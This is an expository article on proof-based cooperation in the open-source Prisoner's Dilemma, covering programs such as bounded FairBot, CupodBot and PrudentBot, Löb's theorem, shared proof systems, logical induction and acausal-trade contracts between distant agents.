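The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved, but agents built on Anthropic's Claude language models wrote most of the code, over about two months. A proof the kernel accepts is equally valid whether a person or a model wrote it, though readers still have to trust the kernel and the definitions.

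The formalisation covers twelve programs and settles 69 of their 78 pairings, counting each program's pairing with itself. Some of these results hold at every budget, such as mutual defection between bounded FairBot and DefectBot. Others hold only above a threshold that nobody has calculated. Even bounded FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot has such a threshold, because the theorem establishes that a short enough proof exists without producing one. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what the programs do by proving theorems about them, since completing the proof searches would be impractical.

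### Bounded FairBot and its mirror image

CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that its opponent defects against it. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs*, a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, left open the outcome of CupodBot's match against bounded FairBot.

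The match between CupodBot and FairBot is difficult to analyze because each program takes its default action only when its proof search fails. CupodBot cooperates only if it finds no proof that FairBot defects, so FairBot would have to prove that this search fails in order to prove that CupodBot cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a symmetry argument. Their axiom requires one of the two action symbols to stand for 0 and the other for 1, but doesn't specify which. Swapping these two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols. Swapping the actions throughout bounded FairBot's program turns it into CupodBot's.

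Now compare what the programs search for when they meet:

- Bounded FairBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with bounded FairBot.
- CupodBot searches for a proof that bounded FairBot defects against CupodBot.

Exchanging the actions turns one of these statements into the other. "Cooperates" becomes "defects", and CupodBot and bounded FairBot swap places. If either statement has a proof of at most *k* symbols, so does the other, and the searches therefore either both succeed or both fail.

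If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But FairBot would then have found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and a sound system can't prove something false. Both searches must therefore fail, so each program takes its default action. FairBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1.

A program appears inside a sentence of arithmetic as a number, and exchanging the action symbols leaves an ordinary number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by an expression that contains the action symbols, so that the exchange also turns the program's name into the name of its mirror image.

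The result holds for any budget that both programs share. It settles the open problem for this system, where the two actions play symmetrical roles. The level-by-level method for modal agents gives the same outcome for the unlimited versions of the two programs, but it ignores proof length.

The table shows the payoff to the program in each row when the budget is large.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Bounded FairBot | CupodBot |
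|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bounded FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, but it does no better than bounded FairBot in any column. It even defects against a copy of itself, because Löb's theorem makes mutual defection provable in that match.

### A program that defects against everyone

The same tools overturned the claim by Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) that DIMCID, another program in their paper, cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The claim seems plausible because CooperateBot never defects.

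Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every opponent once its budget is large enough. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In standard logic, this statement is true whenever DIMCID doesn't cooperate, so a proof that DIMCID defects can be extended to a proof of the statement in a few more steps. Therefore, if there is a short enough proof that DIMCID defects, it does defect. This is the premise of the bounded Löb theorem, which implies that such a proof exists, whatever the opponent does.

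This is the same trap as in the five-and-ten problem. The result also settles another question from the 2022 paper by showing that bounded FairBot defects against DIMCID because a sound system has no proof that DIMCID cooperates.

CIMCIC, a closely related program, avoids this problem. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Finding the proof makes it cooperate, so the "if" part is true and the opponent must cooperate too. DIMCID defects when it finds its proof, which makes the "if" part false, so nothing follows about what the opponent will do. CIMCIC is unexploitable and, like bounded FairBot, cooperates with its own copy when the limit on proof length is large.

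### Why a failed search is hard to certify

A successful search produces a proof that anyone can check, but the only obvious evidence of a failed search is a record of every candidate, which is far longer than the length budget. A shorter certificate might exist, but it can't always fit within the budget.

Duclaux and colleagues use a program they call AntiBot to show that when a program searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols and fails, what it does as a result can't always be proved in *k* symbols or fewer. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. The search can't succeed, because AntiBot would then cooperate and the system would have proved something false. AntiBot therefore defects, but no proof of at most *k* symbols establishes this, because the search would have found it.

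The system can prove that AntiBot defects, but only with proofs longer than *k* symbols. The question for other programs is how much longer such a proof must be.

The program that Duclaux and colleagues call CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. It always cooperates with bounded FairBot, because FairBot's text differs from CupodBot's and a sound system can't prove that they are the same. This is obvious to anyone who trusts the system, but FairBot needs a proof, within its own budget of *k* symbols, that no proof of at most *k* symbols shows the two texts to be identical.

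The system can easily prove that the texts differ, so it would contradict itself if it could also prove that they are the same. FairBot therefore searches for a proof that the system has no contradiction among its proofs of up to about *k* symbols. If a short enough proof exists, both programs cooperate and get 2. If not, FairBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1.

Con(*n*) is the sentence "no proof of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the system can't prove that Con(*n*) holds for every *n*. It can prove Con(*n*) for each *n* by checking every candidate proof, but the resulting proof is huge. The bounded consistency problem is to find how short a proof of Con(*n*) can be.

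Harvey Friedman (in unpublished work from 1979) and Pavel Pudlák (in a 1986 paper) found that ruling out contradictions in proofs of up to *n* symbols takes a proof of at least *n*^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0. If ε were 1/2 and *n* were a million, the proof would need at least about 1,000 symbols. FairBot's limit is hardly more than *n* symbols, so a bound of 2*n* would rule out a proof short enough for FairBot, but this bound doesn't. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that decides whether a proof of about *n* symbols exists.

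The outcomes of all nine undecided pairs depend on questions at least as hard as this one. Each pair includes bounded FairBot or CIMCIC, since these programs cooperate only after finding a proof.

| Opponent | What it does | Undecided against |
|---|---|---|
| DBot | Does the opposite of what its opponent does to DefectBot | Bounded FairBot, CIMCIC |
| EBot | Defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent's move | Bounded FairBot, CIMCIC |
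| CupodTrollBot | Defects only if it proves that its opponent is exactly CupodBot | Bounded FairBot, CIMCIC |
| DupocTrollBot | Defects only if it proves that its opponent is exactly bounded FairBot | CIMCIC |
| DIMDID | Defects if it proves "if I defect, my opponent defects" | Bounded FairBot |
| CupodBot | Defects if it proves that its opponent defects | CIMCIC |

DBot shows how the problem can arise even when the opponent doesn't search for proofs. Bounded FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. DBot simulates that match and cooperates because FairBot defects in it. To prove that DBot cooperates, FairBot must prove that its own search fails against DefectBot.

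PrudentBot has the same difficulty. Its unlimited version needs PA+1 to check how its opponent plays against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues define a bounded PrudentBot that makes both of its checks in one system with one budget. It cooperates with bounded FairBot and with its own copy if the necessary consistency proofs fit in the budget, and defects against both otherwise. A much larger budget for the DefectBot check would be the natural substitute for PA+1, since a long enough proof can prove that a shorter search fails.

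The undecided pairs might matter little in practice. To test this, Duclaux and colleagues used the same payoffs as here to simulate populations of eight of the programs, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Two of the undecided pairs occur among these eight. When they assumed that the missing proofs don't fit, all 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation. When they assumed that the proofs do fit, 959 did, and the other 41 were still at full defection when the simulation ended. Cooperation is common either way in this small set of programs, though in a different set the outcome could depend more on whether the proofs fit.

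### Confidence before a proof

Bounded FairBot treats a statement it has almost proved the same as one that is obviously false. An agent short of time might do better by assigning a degree of confidence to each statement. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Whether a particular program cooperates is such a consequence, so the reasoner would have to assign cooperation a probability of 0 or 1 from the start.

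Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, drops this assumption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains it as a stock market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets a price for every share each day, and a price of 50 cents means that it gives the sentence a probability of 50 per cent. Levine describes a slow process of deduction that keeps revealing new theorems during trading. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader who calculates in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from its prices.

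This condition can force prices to change before any proof is found. Suppose an agent considers a long series of programs of a certain type, all of which eventually turn out to cooperate. If the agent kept pricing "this program cooperates" at 50 cents, a trader who noticed the pattern could buy a share for each program and make 50 cents on each. That profit would grow without limit as the series continued, so the prices for later programs must approach $1, even before the agent can prove that they cooperate.

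The same reasoning applies to Con(*n*). Each of these sentences eventually gets a proof, so a trader could profit without limit if the sentences' prices stayed low as *n* grew. A logical inductor can therefore become confident that a long search will find no contradiction, without the proof that bounded FairBot needs. It could be nearly sure that CupodTrollBot cooperates, while bounded FairBot defects because it can't find a short enough proof.

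Confidence of this kind doesn't provide the guarantee that a proof does. An agent with accurate estimates that cooperated whenever it was 90 per cent sure of its partner would lose 1 unit of payoff in one case out of ten. High confidence alone also isn't a reason to cooperate, since the link between the two choices would still have to exceed 1/3.

A distant agent could run a logical inductor without any contact with its partner, because proofs, not observations, settle the bets. But the guarantee that prices become accurate applies only in the long run and sets no date for any particular price. Two agents that start from the same axioms will eventually agree on every sentence those axioms prove or refute, yet when they have to act, they may still disagree about whether either of them will cooperate.

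## What two agents must share to prove things about each other

Two agents don't need the same list of axioms to cooperate by proof, although in the results so far both searched for proofs in the same system. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, fixes one proof system for both players at the start, as does *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). Programmers who meet beforehand can agree on a system. Two civilisations that never meet will each have written down their own axioms for arithmetic, in their own notation, and the lists are unlikely to match.

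### A common core

Suppose agent 1 searches for proofs in a system S1 and agent 2 in a system S2. Let A be the sentence "agent 1 cooperates with agent 2" and B the sentence "agent 2 cooperates with agent 1". Each agent is a FairBot, so agent 1 cooperates if and only if S1 proves B, and agent 2 cooperates if and only if S2 proves A.

Now suppose that S1 and S2 both extend Peano Arithmetic (PA), meaning that they prove everything PA proves, and that PA can verify this. Writing □ for provability in PA, PA can prove the following:

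1. If S1 proves B, then A. If S2 proves A, then B. Both follow from the programs.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both sentences contains a proof of each.
3. If □B, then S1 proves B. If □A, then S2 proves A. Both hold because the systems extend PA.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 to 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves B, so does S1, and agent 1 cooperates. Since PA proves A, so does S2, and agent 2 cooperates. Each gets 2. Only line 3 is not in the proof for two FairBots that use the same system.

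Barasz and colleagues state the condition in a remark, without writing out the derivation. In their version, the common core can be any system for which Löb's theorem holds, as long as both agents' systems prove everything the core proves, and the core can prove that they do. PA is one choice, and a weaker arithmetic would also work.

Line 3 applies this containment to only two sentences, so the systems can contradict each other on many others. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot uses PA+1, which is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but the FairBots still cooperate because the proof uses only PA.

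Agents can also find a core by comparing their systems. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* considers three agents whose systems all extend PA, and treats whatever all three systems prove as the theorems of a joint system. If each agent adds only finitely many axioms to PA, the joint system is PA plus the axiom that at least one agent's additions are all true. For the two contradictory systems above, this axiom would be "PA is consistent or PA is inconsistent", which logic alone proves, so their joint system is just PA. Each of the three agents cooperates if its own system proves that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if the joint system proves everyone will cooperate, they will. Payor's lemma then shows that they all cooperate. The agents don't need to agree on a core in advance, but each has to know what systems the others use.

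When searches have no length limit, one of the two systems can be much weaker than PA. Suppose agent 1 uses PA, and agent 2's system can do little more than check finished calculations. If agent 1 cooperates, its search has ended with a proof, and agent 2's system can check the record of that search. This proves A, that agent 1 cooperates, so agent 2 cooperates too. PA can verify this reasoning, so it proves A → B. PA also proves □B → A, because agent 1's program cooperates if it finds a proof of B. Together these give □B → B, and by Löb's theorem PA proves B. The condition that Barasz and colleagues give is sufficient for cooperation, but not always necessary.

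### When the core is missing or hidden

Some respectable proof systems have no useful overlap with PA. The logician Alfred Tarski axiomatised the arithmetic of the real numbers in a system where every statement in its language can be proved or disproved. But the language can't single out the whole numbers, so it can't describe programs or proofs. An agent that searched for proofs in this system couldn't state, and so couldn't prove, that its partner cooperates. It would always defect, and a FairBot facing it would defect too.

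Two agents can also share a prover without being able to tell that they do. Suppose agent 1 is an ordinary FairBot that uses PA, so it cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Agent 2 follows the same rule if PA is consistent, and defects against everyone if it is not. Assuming that PA is sound, it is also consistent, so agent 2 accepts exactly the same proofs as agent 1.

Yet both defect. To prove that agent 2 cooperates, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do. Agent 1 therefore finds no proof and defects. Since A is then false, PA has no proof of it, so agent 2 defects too. They get 0 each, when they could have had 2. Agent 2 is the simplest of the slower versions of FairBot that Barasz and colleagues describe. If agent 1 searched in PA+1 instead, it would have the consistency of PA as an axiom, and both would cooperate.

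A stronger proof system lets an agent recognise more partners. PrudentBot can safely use a stronger system to check how its opponent plays against DefectBot, because it still requires a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot has only one check, so if it uses a stronger system, its safety depends on more axioms.

### What changes with limited budgets

Critch's result for agents with different programs and budgets assumes that both use the same proof system and notation. Each agent adds an allowance to its budget that depends on the length ℓ of its opponent's program and on a margin in the proof. If the margin is (log₂ *k*)², the theorem requires an allowance of more than 6ℓ² symbols, which is more than 6 million symbols for an opponent whose program is 1,000 symbols long.

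If the systems differ, it also matters how much longer a core proof can become when an agent rewrites it in its own system. Suppose that a core proof of *n* symbols takes at most *n*³ symbols in either agent's system, and that the core can prove this. An agent that searches proofs of up to a million symbols is then sure to find a theorem only if the core proves it in 100 symbols or fewer.

The agents can still cooperate. If both have budget *k*, each is sure to find anything that the core proves in about the cube root of *k* symbols. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem requires only that this length grow faster than log *k*, provided that checking a proof takes a number of symbols proportional to the proof's length. The cube root does, so the agents cooperate once *k* is large enough, though the threshold may be much higher than with a single system.

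If rewriting makes proofs exponentially longer, the argument fails. A budget of *k* then covers core proofs of only about log *k* symbols, which is too short for the theorem. Notation alone can cause this, because numbers are exponentially longer in PA's basic notation than in binary. A civilisation that used the basic notation would have the same theorems, but its agents might run out of budget before proving anything about a partner.

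A limit on proof length also keeps an agent from proving that the other cooperates by using a full record of the other's finished proof search. That record is far longer than the search's own length limit, so an agent could use it only if its own limit were astronomically larger. Agents with similar limits must therefore rely on the argument that uses a shared core supporting Löb's theorem.

### False axioms and contradictions

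The derivation of cooperation doesn't assume that S1 or S2 is sound, though each agent's safety does depend on the soundness of its own system, and only its own.

A consistent system can still be unsafe. One example is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, assuming that PA is consistent. Suppose agent 1 uses this system against a program that cooperates only if it finds a PA proof that 0 = 1. The program will never find one, so it always defects. But agent 1's false axiom implies that such a proof exists, so agent 1 can prove the false statement that the program cooperates. Agent 1 then cooperates and gets −1, while the program gets 3.

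If S2 is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including "my opponent cooperates" for every opponent. Agent 2 therefore behaves exactly like CooperateBot, although its designers meant it to be a FairBot. Oesterheld likewise notes that proof-based programs using PA would cooperate with everyone if PA were inconsistent. Choosing an inconsistent system is a realistic mistake. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system that Gottlob Frege had spent years building as a foundation for arithmetic.

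Agent 1 is still safe, because it acts only on what S1 proves. If S1 is PA, agent 1 can check the proof of the contradiction in S2 and conclude that agent 2 cooperates. Both then cooperate and get 2. Because S2 is inconsistent, agent 2 gets −1 against both DefectBot and PrudentBot. No sound system can prove that agent 2 defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3, even if it never finds the contradiction.

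If agent 1 adopted agent 2's axioms to enlarge the common core, it would lose its protection, because any contradiction in S2 would become a contradiction in S1. Two systems that each look sound can also be inconsistent when combined, as PA+1 is with the system that contradicts it. The agents are therefore safer relying on what both systems prove than pooling their axioms.

A contradiction in an agent's proof system does little harm if every proof of it is much longer than the agent's budget. The proof that DefectBot defects is short, so if agent 2 could prove within its budget that DefectBot cooperates, it would need only a few more symbols to prove a contradiction. A larger budget can be long enough to prove the contradiction, which would turn a FairBot into a CooperateBot.

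### Provers and simulators

Agents may also differ in whether they use proofs at all. In a 2022 note, Oesterheld considers four programs that different researchers designed for robust cooperation: FairBot, CIMCIC, grounded FairBot, and PrudentBot with a small change to its second check. Any two of them cooperate, under a mild condition on PrudentBot's check, and each pair is a program equilibrium if ε, grounded FairBot's chance of cooperating outright, is at most 2/3. CliqueBot, which compares program texts, doesn't cooperate with any of the four.

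The proof that CIMCIC and grounded FairBot cooperate doesn't need Löb's theorem. Grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies what CIMCIC does, so if CIMCIC cooperates, grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate too. PA can prove this implication directly from grounded FairBot's program, and this is the proof CIMCIC searches for.

The original PrudentBot wouldn't cooperate with grounded FairBot, because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.01, any θ up to 0.99 leads to mutual cooperation. With a higher θ, PrudentBot defects and gets 0.03 on average, while grounded FairBot gets −0.01.

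PA has no built-in notion of chance, so Oesterheld gives each random program a random string of 0s and 1s as an extra input. If grounded FairBot cooperates outright whenever the first seven digits are all 0, then ε is 1/128. To prove in PA that it defects against DefectBot with probability at least 127/128, it is enough to show that it defects for each of the other 127 possible values of those seven digits.

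Grounded FairBot has no axioms, so when it meets FairBot, only FairBot has a proof system. FairBot has to prove how Grounded FairBot behaves, and Grounded FairBot has to be able to run FairBot's program. Levine reports that advocates of simulation consider it more robust and less mind-bending than the Löbian approach. But a simulator that faces a proof-searching partner has to run the partner's whole search, so it needs at least as much computing power as the partner. Oesterheld mostly leaves limits on proof length aside, so his results don't show how large those limits would have to be.

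### Would distant agents arrive at the same core?

The case that distant agents will converge on the same mathematics is strongest for arithmetic. An agent that gets arithmetic wrong will miscount its stores and mispredict how its machines behave, so experience pushes capable agents towards the same truths. A civilisation that built its mathematics on finite sets instead of numbers could still arrive at a system equivalent to Peano arithmetic (PA), and standard set theory proves a translation of every theorem of PA. Two civilisations could therefore share PA even if they disagreed about infinite sets or about which axioms are obvious.

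PA, or something close to it, is simple enough that it might also be a focal point, an option that stands out to agents who have to match each other's choice without communicating. The agents don't have to choose exactly the same system, since the argument works for any shared core strong enough to support Löb's theorem.

Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different Gödel encodings, which are ways to turn texts into numbers. An agent that knows its partner's program also knows the partner's encoding and can work out a translation. Without that knowledge, it would have to guess from a vast number of possible encodings. Fifteen symbols can take the code numbers 1 to 15 in more than a trillion orders, and there are countless other ways to encode texts.

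It's harder to settle which symbol stands for which action. In the system of *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, any proof stays valid when the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. So an agent can't tell from the shared mathematics that one symbol means leaving living planets wild and the other means using them. It has to work this out from what it knows about its partner's world.

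Misreading the other agent's program could lead an agent to defect against one that cooperates. Suppose both agents are FairBots, and agent 2 has correctly identified agent 1 as one. Agent 1 has confused the two actions in agent 2's program, so it takes agent 2 for CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. In that system, FairBot defects against CupodBot if they have the same budget. Agent 1 therefore defects, while agent 2 cooperates and gets −1. Agent 2's proof was valid, but it applied to a FairBot that had read agent 2's program correctly.

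The agents might also choose different conditions for cooperating. A comment on *is there only one fairbot*, whose author worked with the AI model Claude, goes through the simplest candidates. These depend only on whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates, that it defects, or a contradiction. Up to logical equivalence, four such conditions are unexploitable:

| Cooperate if and only if | Cooperates with its own copy? |
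|---|---|
| Never | No |
| PA proves a contradiction | No |
| PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and PA is consistent | No |
| PA proves that the opponent cooperates | Yes |

The third is the agent that used the same prover as FairBot, though FairBot couldn't tell, and the last is FairBot itself. An agent looking for the simplest safe condition that works against its own copy would therefore arrive at FairBot, which supports the idea that FairBot is a natural choice.

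There are endless variants with more complicated conditions. An agent could cooperate if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates, or add a third layer, or use PA+1. These variants all cooperate with FairBot and with one another, because each needs only some kind of proof that the other cooperates. Conflicts arise when a condition includes a further test, such as the one that makes PrudentBot defect against the two-layer version. Two civilisations could therefore share all of PA and still fail to cooperate because one chose a stricter test.

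Agents seem likely to arrive at some common arithmetic, at least if they build computers. It is much less clear that they would base their choices on proofs. An agent that normally decides by learned rules of thumb would first have to judge whether switching to proofs would benefit it. That depends on how its partners would respond, which it would have to estimate by the same rules of thumb, so agents that agree about arithmetic might still disagree about whether to switch.

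### Deferring to a shared computation

Even with a common core, proving what another civilisation will do could be infeasible if its decision procedure is huge and messy. A proposal from online discussions of acausal trade avoids most of this work. Each agent lets a small computation, called a contract, influence its actions. The contract computes what each party should do in its situation, and each party does its own part. Since both run the same computation, they get the same answer. Both can understand the contract perfectly while knowing little about each other or even themselves.

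For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the contract could be a short program that chooses the pair of actions with the highest total payoff and assigns each agent its action. Mutual cooperation has a total payoff of 4, one-sided cooperation 2, and mutual defection 0, so the contract assigns cooperation to both. Neither agent has to simulate the other or prove anything about the other's full program, though each still needs some reason to think that the other will follow the contract.

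The agents have to let the contract influence them before they know what it will recommend. If each waited to see the answer, it could read "cooperate", infer that its partner would cooperate, and gain 1 by defecting. People similarly agree to follow laws and social norms without knowing everything they will require. Like a law, a contract covers only part of what its parties do, and its aims need not exactly match those of any one party.

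A contract can also deal with a whole class of agents without identifying any of them. Suppose a project is worthwhile only if at least a thousand civilisations contribute. The contract could have its followers contribute only if their estimated number is at least a thousand. This requires estimating roughly how many agents follow the contract, but not knowing who or where they are.

One critic of the proposal asked how it would apply if a perfect predictor, somewhere beyond your reach, will give $1 million to charity if you burn $1,000, and only $1,000 if you don't. A defender replied that the facts of the situation, which you and the predictor both know, serve as the contract. They imply that you should burn the money, and the predictor acts on the same implication. The defender conceded that the idea of a contract adds little here, and is more useful when applying the contract requires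 examining a situation and working out what to do.

The agents must also converge on the same contract without communicating. The proposal is that they would come across useful contracts while considering simple programs in general, much as separately trained neural networks may develop similar internal circuits. Since no single contract is likely to stand out, an agent would give some influence to many at once. Matching contracts is harder than matching proof systems, because two proof systems can differ a great deal and still share a core, while two nearly identical contracts may recommend different bargains. Each agent would then carry out its half of an agreement that the other never adopted.

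## Reasoning about a partner that cannot be observed

The programs that cooperate by proof all have their partner's code. A reader of LaVictoire's announcement of this work remarked that people rarely have reliable access to the source code of a stranger they meet. Distant agents never have that access, and at most each has a probability distribution over the partners it might have. LaVictoire listed reasoning from probabilities instead of certainty as a task for later work.

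### Where the probabilities could come from

An agent can start from physics. If the same laws hold everywhere, it can estimate how often planets form, how long they stay warm and what chemistry they allow. Estimating how often life begins is harder, because every agent finds itself somewhere life began, however rare that is.

Evolution narrows the range of what an unseen partner might be like. Competition favours agents that can plan and gather resources, and greater intelligence helps with almost any aim, so a capable agent can expect other capable agents to exist somewhere. These arguments help predict a civilisation's broad abilities, but they are much less useful for predicting whether it will do a favour for a stranger it can never observe.

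An agent could also give simpler programs more weight. A standard rule halves a program's weight for each extra binary digit in its text. If the agent applies this rule directly to possible partners, it gives almost all the weight to the wrong ones. DefectBot needs only one instruction, while FairBot needs a set of axioms and a proof checker. If these took 1,000 more digits, FairBot would have about 10⁻³⁰¹ of DefectBot's weight.

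It makes more sense to apply the rule to laws of nature, since simple laws can produce agents with very long programs after billions of years. But the agent still has to reason about physics and evolution to work out which agents the laws produce. The weights also depend on the language it writes the programs in. If translating between two civilisations' languages takes 100 binary digits, the weights they give the same program could differ by a factor of about 10³⁰.

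In an online discussion of acausal trade, a critic objected that nobody had modelled cooperation among all programs, only among programs chosen because they cooperate. The critic suggested taking every program in some very simple language and asking how often acausal trade arises among them. The traders might be very rare. They might also be vastly outnumbered by programs that, because of a modelling error, do favours for partners that don't exist.

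Nobody could carry out this census exactly, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever stops. Researchers could list all the short programs and run each for a limited time, but those programs would probably be too short to reason about one another. The theorems therefore show what certain partners would do, but not how common such partners are.

### Whether the partner exists

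Suppose an agent has one possible partner, which exists with probability *e*. The link between their choices is 0.9 if the partner exists and zero if it doesn't, so the overall link is 0.9*e*. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 in either case and is worthwhile only if the overall link exceeds 1/3, so *e* must exceed about 0.37.

At *e* = 0.5, cooperating yields 0.35 more than defecting on average, but at *e* = 0.3 it yields 0.19 less. Even an exact copy isn't worth helping if the probability that it exists is below 1/3. This threshold is lower when helping takes less from the agent. If helping reduced the agent's own payoff by 0.1 instead of 1 and still gave the partner 3, cooperating would be worthwhile whenever *e* exceeded about 0.04.

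To put the critic's worry about modelling errors in these terms, suppose that only one in ten of the agents that reason their way into such a trade has a real partner. An agent that can't tell whether its partner is real should then set *e* at 0.1, and it loses 0.73 on average by cooperating.

A link of 0.9 also assumes that the partner considers the agent likely enough to exist. A partner that thinks the agent probably doesn't exist will defect whatever the agent does, which makes the link zero. Two civilisations that each assign a probability of 0.3 to the other's existence would both defect. If both do exist, each misses a gain of 2.

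When the partner could be of several kinds, each kind contributes its probability multiplied by its link:

| Possible partner | Probability | Link | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defects | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons like the agent | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The total of 0.36 is just above the threshold, so the agent should cooperate. Partners that always cooperate raise its expected payoff, but they give it no reason to cooperate in return.

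Doubt can matter less when there are many possible partners, as in evidential cooperation in large worlds. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein argues that doubts about whether others reason acausally, or similarly enough, need no separate treatment, because an agent can include them in its probabilities for the different types of agent. In the earlier example of a large number of agents, half of whom share the agent's aims, cooperating is worthwhile if the agent's link with the other half is more than a third of its link with its own half. If only one agent in a hundred on each side reasons acausally, both links shrink by the same factor, so the comparison doesn't change.

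The doubts don't cancel if they apply mainly to one group. Suppose all the like-minded agents reason acausally but only half of the others do. The link with that half must then be more than two-thirds as strong as the link with the like-minded agents, instead of more than one-third.

### Programs that act on beliefs

An agent that is unsure of its partner's program can look for proofs about each likely candidate instead of requiring one about the actual program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* presents such a model. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which is a probability distribution over a fixed set of programs. It works out which of these candidates it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their total probability reaches a set level, called its caution.

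Suppose FairBot believes there is a 50 per cent chance that its partner is a bounded FairBot, a 30 per cent chance that it is CooperateBot and a 20 per cent chance that it is DefectBot. FairBot would cooperate with the first two, which have a combined probability of 0.8. It therefore cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9.

This version of FairBot can be exploited. It has proofs that the candidates it counts would cooperate with a FairBot they had identified with certainty, but the real opponent may be a candidate it doesn't count, or may be unsure that it faces a FairBot. The caution level is also fixed, whatever the payoffs. If all the candidates FairBot counts would cooperate only in return for cooperation, the payoffs here would justify cooperating whenever the total exceeds 1/3.

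Duclaux and colleagues tested the model with eight programs. Six are CooperateBot, DefectBot, bounded FairBot, CupodBot, DBot and EBot. The other two are TitForTatBot, which copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot, and OBot, which cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

The beliefs come from two kinds of signal, behavioural and syntactic, each based on a distance between programs. The behavioural distance is the number of the eight opponents that two programs treat differently. The syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program. In both cases, a candidate's probability falls exponentially with its distance from the actual opponent.

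For example, suppose that each unit of behavioural distance divides a candidate's weight by about 2.7. The paper's table of outcomes then implies that a program facing FairBot receives a belief of 67 per cent for FairBot, 9 per cent each for TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot, and about 5 per cent for the other four combined. If that program is also a FairBot, the candidates it would cooperate with total 77 per cent. If its opponent switches to DefectBot, that total drops to 4 per cent. At a caution of 0.7, the switch therefore makes FairBot defect, and the opponent's payoff falls from 2 to 0.

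Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. At 0, the signal reveals nothing, and at 1 it identifies the opponent. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.14 means the signal removes 0.42 bits. The table gives the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

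| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Programs with a caution of 0.5 can cooperate fully on quite weak signals, but programs that require certainty need full transparency. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every level.

The researchers again used replicator dynamics to see which equilibrium would prevail, simulating populations of randomly matched programs in which the more successful ones spread. Every population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold. Below it, populations settled on mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency with the behavioural signal, where they cycled without settling and mutual cooperation occurred about a fifth of the time.

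The signals in this experiment are a more reliable guide to the opponent's identity than a distant agent's evidence would be. The actual opponent is at distance zero from itself, so no other candidate ever gets a higher probability. With the behavioural signal, a program that picked the most likely candidate would identify its opponent correctly at any transparency above 0. The transparency measure does not reflect this because it is based on one candidate drawn at random from the belief, while the programs receive the whole belief. An agent that infers its partner's program from physics and evolution could easily give the highest probability to the wrong one.

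The single threshold also depends on an unproved assumption that certain proofs about DBot and EBot are too long for bounded FairBot to find within its budget. If FairBot can find them, strong signals still lead to full cooperation. But at the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and then return.

The choice of programs also matters. With full transparency, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100 to 97.5 per cent when the researchers added CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot. DupocTrollBot cooperates with DefectBot but defects against FairBot, so it helps defectors survive where FairBots are rare. Then adding CIMCIC and DIMDID brought the share back to 100 per cent. These changes are small, but they came from adding only two programs at a time, and each program has endless variants.

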